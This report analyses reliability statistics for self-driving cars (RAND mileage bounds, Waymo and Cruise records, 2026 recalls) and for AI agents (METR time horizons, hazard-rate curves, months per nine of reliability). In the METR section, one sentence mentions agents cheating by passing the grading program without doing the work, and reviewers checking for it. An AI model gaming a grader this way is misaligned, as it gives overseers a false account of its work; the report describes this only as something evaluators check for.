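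Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a minimum, because even a very good car will eventually be in a fatal crash. The chance of driving 275 million miles without a death would be 5% for a car exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for one twice as safe, and 74% for one ten times as safe. If one death occurred, the same standard of proof would require about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true fatality rate is 20% lower than theirs, a tester needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the automated cars about 99. Chance typically shifts the automated cars' count by about the square root of 99, or 10. The gap of 25 deaths is then two and a half times the usual random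 variation, just enough to be convincing in most repetitions of the test.

The formula behind this figure is

n = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human failure rate and λ₁ the car's. The number 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, while a halving of the death rate would take about 1.1 billion.

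Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
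| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars.

### The assumptions

The calculation assumes a finished car with a constant failure rate, used in unchanging conditions, but developers revise the software throughout testing. Miles driven on older versions make a new version look less safe than it is if it has improved, and safer than it is if a repair has introduced a serious fault. Kalra and Paddock therefore expected that improvements during testing might increase the number of miles required.

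Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Since 2014 it has been between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which would put the minimum number of miles between roughly 215 and 270 million. Their rate also included motorcycle deaths, and motorcyclists die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and raise the minimum.

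The website Driverless Future objected in 2016 that the study should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths. The objection is correct, because several deaths in the same crash are not independent events. But by the site's own calculations, counting crashes raises the minimum by only 6%, to 291 million miles, while lowering the confidence level to 50% cuts it to 67 million. At that level, a car no safer than human drivers would have an even chance of passing.

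### Evidence that comes sooner

A more serious objection is that a developer has evidence besides fatality-free miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a tester can compare injury rates after far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a car halves the injury rate takes about 16 million miles. In practice, researchers published a comparison after 7.1 million miles of Waymo's driverless service. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the result as an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury.

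Inferring deaths from injuries also assumes that the ratio between them stays roughly the same when a computer drives. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, and a computer can't be impaired by it. But a computer may also make mistakes that a person would not, such as failing to recognize an unusual obstacle at high speed, so automated cars could have either fewer or more deaths per injury than human drivers.

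Near misses, such as emergency braking or a test driver's last-second takeover, are even more frequent. Developers can use them to find a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt. But to estimate a crash rate from them, a developer needs to know how many near misses correspond to one crash, and that ratio can change with every software update. For a similar reason, Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, which occur when a test driver or the car itself ends automated driving, though they consider such trends useful for planning tests.

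By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, about as many as Kalra and Paddock say are needed to prove a 20% improvement. A simulator can also repeat a rare situation thousands of times. But simulated miles are only as reliable as the simulator, which developers have to check against real driving.

Zhao and colleagues worked out how much such prior evidence could save. Suppose that before any road testing an assessor has confidence θ that the car's fatality rate is at most ε, a very low engineering target. The assessor wants to know whether the rate is below a less demanding limit p. Many different sets of beliefs fit this description, and Zhao and colleagues take the least favorable one. For n miles without a death, their result is approximately

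confidence = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose the target is a fatality rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this target needs about 69 million fatality-free miles to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, practically the same as in the RAND study, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The savings therefore come entirely from the earlier evidence, and they are justified only if the assessor has good grounds for being 90% sure that an untested car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

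Lorenzo Strigini, who coauthored this work and the 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability, still defends the RAND conclusion. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), he calls it right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. He thinks it is more realistic to include other evidence, since nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in advance. But strong claims remain hard to prove even with that evidence.

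Strigini also distinguishes deciding whether to allow a car into mass use from judging whether a large fleet already in use has proved safe. Kalra and Paddock addressed the first question, and their imagined fleet had only 100 cars. A commercial service can accumulate miles much faster. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), which is nearly the minimum in the RAND study. But Waymo had to decide that the cars were safe enough to run without drivers before it could collect any of those miles.

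## Self-driving cars from test drives to driverless service, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 one of Google's test cars made the first trip on public roads with nobody at the wheel. By early 2020 the project, renamed Waymo, was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, 5% to 10% of them without a driver. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

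The fall in the cars' failure rate is harder to follow than the growth of the service. The longest public record comes from California, where companies that test automated cars with a human at the wheel must report their disengagements each year.

### Miles per disengagement

Under the state's definition, quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*, a company must report a disengagement when it detects a failure of the technology or when safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. Routine handovers don't count. In 2015 Google's rate was 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1,250 miles. In 2020 Waymo had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles, according to The Robot Report.

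| Year | Miles per disengagement | Nines gained over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1,250 | |
| 2016 | about 5,000 | 0.60 |
| 2017 | about 5,600 | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 0.29 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 0.08 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 0.36 |

The 2016 figure comes from Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017), the 2017 figure from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and the 2018 figure from a Waymo blog post (2019). The distance between disengagements grew 24-fold over the five years, which is 1.4 nines, or 0.28 a year. At this pace, each nine takes about 3.6 years.

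At the 2015 rate, 97% of 40-mile rides would pass without a disengagement, but the disengagement rate still had to fall more than tenfold before the public could ride without a driver.

The gains behind this average were very uneven, with two good years followed by almost no progress. Part of the unevenness is chance. With only 21 disengagements in 2020, the true distance between them could plausibly have been anywhere from 20,000 to 48,000 miles, so the five-year gain could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.6 nines.

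Waymo's next filing reported 292 disengagements in 2021, or one about every 7,900 miles, which reversed much of the earlier gain. Waymo attributed the increase to the introduction of a new vehicle. From 2015 to 2021, reliability improved by 0.8 nines, or 0.13 a year, less than half the pace that the 2020 figure suggests.

Since December 2017 companies have had to report the exact date of each disengagement, which lets statisticians fit the reliability growth models that software engineers use. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fits such models to 224 Waymo disengagements over two years and 2.7 million miles. On the best of the paper's standard curves, Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to about 0.05 per 1,000 miles, a gain of 0.15 nines a year.

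Even this modest trend is uncertain. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) grouped the same events by month and found that the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what chance alone would produce. Once they allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the decline from zero. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a gain of about 0.27 nines a year to a slight loss.

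The five-year figures also look too good compared with older engineering records. Waymo's total distance on public roads rose from 1.3 million miles through 2015 to more than 20 million by 2020, about 15 times as much, while disengagements became 24 times rarer. On Duane's log-log plot, that is a slope of about 1.2, twice the top of the range NIST considers typical. Some of the difference may be real, since Waymo also tested in simulation and could redesign its software instead of fixing one fault at a time, but some probably comes from the way companies count disengagements.

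### Who decides what counts

Companies choose where they test. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017) reports that most of Waymo's California miles in 2016 were on surface streets in and around Mountain View. Cruise and Zoox later did much of their testing in San Francisco. A company's disengagement rate can therefore fall on easier streets or rise on harder ones even if its software stays the same.

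Companies also judge whether a takeover was necessary. If a test driver brakes because the car is approaching a double-parked truck too quickly, but the company concludes that the car would have stopped in time, it has no failure to report. A cautious test driver produces more of these borderline cases than a relaxed one, and Robohub calls the statistic messy because different teams report different things. The measure also misses hazardous driving if the test driver doesn't take over, as Pan and colleagues point out.

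Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies testing self-driving cars in California questioned the value of the disengagement data. A year later, Waymo wrote that the metrics "provide limited value" in assessing its system, according to Transport Topics. Companies have an obvious interest in playing down a public ranking, but the record of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, supports their criticism. Cruise had no disengagements in the last three months of 2020 and averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement over the year, almost the same as Waymo, so by this measure the two were equally ready to remove the driver.

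### Cruise's crash in October 2023

By 2023 Cruise had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. On October 2 that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit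 to test without a driver.

A count of crashes per mile includes the accident as a single event, and another driver caused the first impact. But the accident exposed a fault that the averages had not, and that a failure rate cannot capture if it gives every failure the same weight. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but the software also did it when a person was trapped under the car. Nobody outside the company could tell how many other situations the software would misread in a similar way.

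However, reliability was only part of the reason Cruise collapsed. The DMV also objected to the company's disclosures, and regulators might have treated a more open company less severely.

### Finding and fixing rare situations

A developer can fix only the problems it knows about, and a small fleet takes a long time to encounter rare ones. At the pace of Waymo's 2020 testing in California, the company would encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about once every 16 years. When its driverless total reached 170 million miles, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to encounter the same situation every two or three weeks. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has said that the fleet experiences every week or month what a human driver may see once in a lifetime.

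Tesla instead relies on its customers for test miles, selling them cars with software that steers and brakes while they supervise. Karpathy, who led this work from 2017 to 2022, described the process in talks at the time. Engineers first pick a situation that the software handles badly, such as a stop sign half hidden by a tree. They then send customers' cars a small program that looks for similar scenes and uploads short recordings of them. People and automated tools label the recordings, and the engineers add them to the training data, retrain the network and test it on a collection of earlier hard cases. A new version can also run in customers' cars without controlling them, and engineers can find further problems by looking at where its output differs from what the driver did. The company then releases the update and repeats the process with another situation.

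This process works best for problems that engineers can describe and that occur often enough to fill a training set. Drago Anguelov, a vice president at Waymo, said in a 2021 talk that making machine learning robust where there are almost no examples was an open research problem. Waymo therefore combined learned components with rules from human experts.

Outsiders can't measure Tesla's results as they can Waymo's. Tesla is missing from California's disengagement reports, and a commenter on *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, a 2021 analysis, noted that Tesla doesn't own most of the cars in question. A crash rate for Tesla's supervised cars would measure the software and the attentive human together. Tesla began a small robotaxi pilot in 2025, but calculating a failure rate requires mileage as well as crash reports. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026),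 a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reports that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not. No public data therefore supports Karpathy's guess that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

### Making the task easier

Waymo was able to remove the driver partly because its software improved and partly because it chose an easier task than driving everywhere. No car yet drives itself under all conditions. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they need no supervision within a defined operating domain.

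A restricted domain can be worth as much as years of development. Suppose that a car fails once every 100,000 miles in ordinary city traffic, but once every 100 miles in difficult conditions that make up one mile in 100. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × (1/100,000) + 0.01 × (1/100) ≈ 0.00011

or one failure every 9,100 miles. If the company keeps the car out of the difficult conditions, it fails once every 100,000 miles. The company has gained a full nine without changing the software, and it can spend the following years adding the excluded conditions one at a time.

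When California first allowed Waymo to test without drivers, in 2018, the permit covered parts of Mountain View and four neighboring towns, according to Automotive Fleet. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in a limited form, Austin in 2024. It had tested on freeways for years but did not offer freeway trips to passengers in California until November 2025. They could then ride 45 miles from San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport, Police1 reported.

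Detailed maps also make the task easier. When the lanes, curbs and traffic lights are already mapped, a car mainly has to detect what moves and what has changed. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's published safety record covers only urban roads that the company had already mapped. These maps are least useful where a road crew has just closed a lane.

A car that cannot make sense of a scene can request remote assistance from a person in an operations center, who may choose a lane for it or draw a path to follow. Waymo writes on its safety page that this helped it expand safely, and that the software remains in charge of the driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving" but a highly automated system with many people behind the scenes. Karpathy similarly told Patel that the industry had moved the person out of sight rather than removed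 them.

A car that asks for remote help may be delayed instead of crashing, so a full account of the cars' reliability would also include requests for help per mile. Remote assistance depends on the car detecting that something is wrong, and Cruise's car did not do so when it pulled over.

### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 841 fewer crashes than the expected total of about 1,020. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

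Waymo made this comparison itself, using methods that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. Its crash data come from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The human rates come from police reports in the same places. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

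IIHS independently checked the earlier part of the record, covering Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers reviewed crash reports to decide which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies, only 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. That rate is 68% lower than the human rate. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reported.

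The two analyses agree much less about individual cities:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
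| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns count different kinds of crashes over different periods, and IIHS had data on few miles in Austin. Still, the table shows that the estimated reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate varies little from city to city, while the benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. If human drivers everywhere were as safe as Waymo estimates they are in Phoenix, the overall reduction would be about 66%. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but there is no serious doubt that Waymo has a lower injury rate than human drivers on the streets where it operates.

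The evidence is weaker for rarer outcomes. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 85% and 99%. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough to produce a statistically meaningful one, which is consistent with the RAND calculation.

Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. He is partly right, but about four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 and 2026. A bigger problem may be that a fault introduced last month would hardly affect an average over 271 million miles. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.

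Crash statistics leave out failures that don't end in a crash. The comparison therefore excludes incidents like the one in March 2026, when a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. It also excludes the events that led California to intervene in November.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

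After the order became public on November 17, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem once. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones in a June recall filing, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from any of them.

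Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, which together appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update for hand signals on November 6. As of November 30, its only remedy for the closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for their return.

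These failures were very rare by the standards of most software. Waymo gave nearly 3 million rides in the 40 days that the recall documents cover, so 11 incidents amount to about one in 260,000 rides, or 5.4 nines of reliability per ride. The failure rate per freeway ride must have been considerably higher, because most of the service runs on city streets. But these failures can endanger construction workers, who stand in closed lanes, and a car that fails to recognize one closure can make the same mistake at the next. Three cars made the same error at one site on one day, which would almost never happen if the failures were random and independent.

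The same difficulty with repairs arose with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it. A growth model that assumes perfect repairs would have counted both faults as fixed.

### Nines gained and years spent

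The disengagement record does not show whether each nine takes the same time. The gain was 1.4 nines in five years or 0.8 in six, and the yearly figures vary too much to show whether progress was slowing. Even if each nine took the same time, the work measured in miles would not be constant. Between 2015 and 2020, Waymo's total road mileage grew roughly sevenfold for each nine gained. Continuing at that rate from 1.3 million miles, the first nine would take about 8 million more miles and the second about another 60 million. Waymo's spending on each nine is not public.

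In the later years, however, Waymo's crash rate fell and then levelled off relative to that of human drivers. In September 2024, after about 22 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to The Washington Times (2024). The reduction was 82% at 170 million miles, still 82% at 220 million, as Waymo (2026) reported in June, and 82% again at 271 million. Since the average held steady, the last 100 million miles must have been about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the 170 million before them. On a Duane curve with a slope of 0.5, they would have had fewer than half as many crashes per mile as those first 170 million.

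One reason is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and no software improvement can stop every inattentive driver from rear-ending its cars. Waymo also kept adding cities, and a company's crash rate can stay level if it enters harder territory as its software improves. The rate then reflects how much risk the company accepts, and the progress appears as a larger operating domain, which is not measured in nines of reliability.

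Some of the time it took to expand driverless service after 2020 had little to do with reliability. On November 21, 2025, the California DMV approved Waymo's plan to serve a much larger part of the state, including San Diego. CBS News reported that the company hoped to carry its first passengers there in mid-2026. But Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026). It applied in January and added to the application in May, and the approval took effect on August 14, almost nine months after the DMV's.

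A large company can meet California's testing requirements in much less time. Under rules from April 2026, a manufacturer of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. Driving that far without a failure would rule out only failure rates above one in 17,000 miles.

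Outsiders have a harder time telling whether cost or reliability keeps a fleet small. In 2018 Waymo announced agreements for up to 82,000 vehicles from Chrysler and Jaguar. It had about 600 cars in 2020 and about 2,000 in August 2025, and the November recalls covered 4,488. Karpathy told Patel that the cars were not yet economical because of the equipment, the maintenance and the people who support them remotely. But a company might also keep its fleet small because it doesn't trust the software to drive more miles.

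The delay on freeways is technical. Waymo had years of testing, a permit, suitable cars and paying passengers, but its freeway service stopped twice in 2026 because the software did not reliably recognize closed lanes.

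## Task length and success rates of agents, 2025 and 2026

The tasks people give to agents would take a person anywhere from a few seconds to several weeks. An agent that almost always completes two-minute tasks may fail most ten-hour ones, so a single success rate is of little use to a buyer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer, and repeats the measurement as new models appear. Combined with an assumption about the shape of that fall, its results give an estimate of how long it takes for agents to gain a nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% success.

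### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the agent completes with a stated probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. It describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, which is usually a fraction of the human time for tasks the agent completes.

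METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. METR then connects a model to the tools it needs and runs it about six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, in which the agent passes the grading program without doing the work.

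Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. For a task of length t, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls with length. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve, because it is an ordinary S-shaped logistic curve when task length is on a logarithmic axis. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

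T(p) = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and shorter if β is smaller. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the odds of failure on the original tasks rose by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubled, which puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

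OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, meaning an estimated 50% success rate on tasks of that length. Its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Horizons from March 2025 to November 2026

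In March 2025 the best model METR had tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Since 2019, the leading models' 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days and their 80% horizon every 213 days. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time of agents' time horizons since 2019 stayed at 196 days, the same as in METR's last estimate on the old tasks. But the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 from 109 to 89. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and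 57%.

The suite soon became too easy. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

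Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the trend in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that the 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. This rate applies mainly to work with a clear test of success, as results were weaker on tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

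Horizons also vary by type of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks, according to a post that one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026). If both kinds improve at the November rate, agents would reach a given horizon on screen-based tasks 19 to 24 months later than in software.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

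A METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, since 300 tasks without a failure would rule out failure rates above 1%. METR had 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Only 66 came from its set of very short tasks, and an agent that completed all 66 could still have a failure rate as high as 4.5%.

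The tasks would also need to be nearly free of errors. Broken tasks cap scores just as wrong answer keys do, so if 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Most of the useful tasks would be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. An independent refit, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, supports the premise. It finds that the 80% horizon doubles every 111 to 121 days and the 50% horizon roughly every four months. But METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully independent, and better performance on very long tasks can even lower the calculated 80% horizon. Their similar growth is therefore weak evidence about the 99% horizon, which lies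 much further out on the curve.

### Constant and declining hazard rates

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time if it has not failed already. Success then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope:

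p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 81% of two-hour tasks. This is the compounding of errors over many independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Solving for t gives

T(p) = h ln(1/p) / ln 2

which puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon at about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon at about a seven-hundredth. Ord offered the model as a starting point. It fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve did, with one parameter fewer, and it suggested that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

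GPT-5's results do not fit well with a constant hazard rate, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. METR estimated that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 137 minutes. A constant hazard rate would then predict 80% success on 44-minute tasks, but METR found that GPT-5 reached 80% only on 25-minute tasks.

Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or that mostly fail early. It adds one parameter, k:

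p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Agents do better than the 2025 model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon but worse on shorter ones, so their 99% horizons are probably shorter than Ord had estimated.

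A declining hazard rate can come from differences between tasks rather than from an agent becoming safer as it works. METR compares separate tasks of different lengths and records only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. If an agent's errors cluster on certain tasks, nearly all its successes at greater lengths come from the other tasks, so its success rate falls more slowly with length than its failures on short tasks would suggest. The combined curve then has k below 1, even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. GPT-5's mix of tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved suggests that such clustering explains at least part of Hamilton's result.

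The choice of curve matters little near 50% but a great deal at 99%. For GPT-5, constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of

137 × ln(1/0.99)/ln 2 ≈ 137 × 0.0145 ≈ 2 minutes

A log-logistic curve through both of its measured horizons has β = ln 4/ln(137/25) ≈ 0.815, and therefore a 99% horizon of

137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) ≈ 0.49 minutes, or 29 seconds

A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives

137 × 0.0145^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.12 minutes, or 7 seconds

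A Weibull curve drawn through the same two GPT-5 points as the log-logistic curve has k ≈ 0.67 and a 99% horizon of 14 seconds. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data, but says the data aren't enough to choose between the two and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### From doubling time to time per nine

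For tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, all three curves reduce to nearly the same formula. The failure rate on a task of length t is approximately

c (t/h)^s

where c is a constant and s is 1 for constant hazard, β for the log-logistic curve and k for the Weibull. On a task of fixed length, an agent gains a nine when h grows enough to divide this rate by ten. The horizon must therefore grow by a factor of

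10^(1/s)

which takes log2(10)/s, or about 3.32/s, doublings. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time per nine is

3.32 D/s

With D = 3.6, this is about 12/s months.

| Curve | GPT-5's 99% horizon | Growth in the 50% horizon per nine | Doublings per nine | Months per nine at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 minutes | 10 times | 3.3 | 12 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.815 | 29 seconds | 17 times | 4.1 | 15 |
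| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 7 seconds | 46 times | 5.5 | 20 |

The months in the last column were calculated for this report from METR's doubling time and these curves. Neither METR nor Ord has published them. Ord worked out only the constant-hazard case, in 2025, when the doubling time was seven months, and found that each additional nine of reliability would take about two years.

If the horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate and the curve keeps its shape, each additional nine takes about the same calendar time. The step from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than later ones because the approximation is less accurate at 90%.

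An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds at a task that takes a person one hour about 94% of the time on the constant-hazard curve and about 86% on the Weibull curve. At the November rate of progress, its success rate on that task would reach 99% after nine months and 99.9% after 21 months on the constant-hazard curve. On the Weibull curve, it would take 24 months to reach 99% and 44 months to reach 99.9%.

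### Equal time and growing budgets

Even if each nine took the same time, later nines would take more work, because AI developers have been spending more on computing, data and staff. If each nine takes 12 months and a developer's spending doubles every year, each nine costs twice as much as the one before, and the first four together cost 15 times as much as the first alone. If each nine takes 20 months instead, it costs about 3.2 times as much as the one before. Similarly, on Duane's curve, equal time per nine required exponentially growing test exposure.

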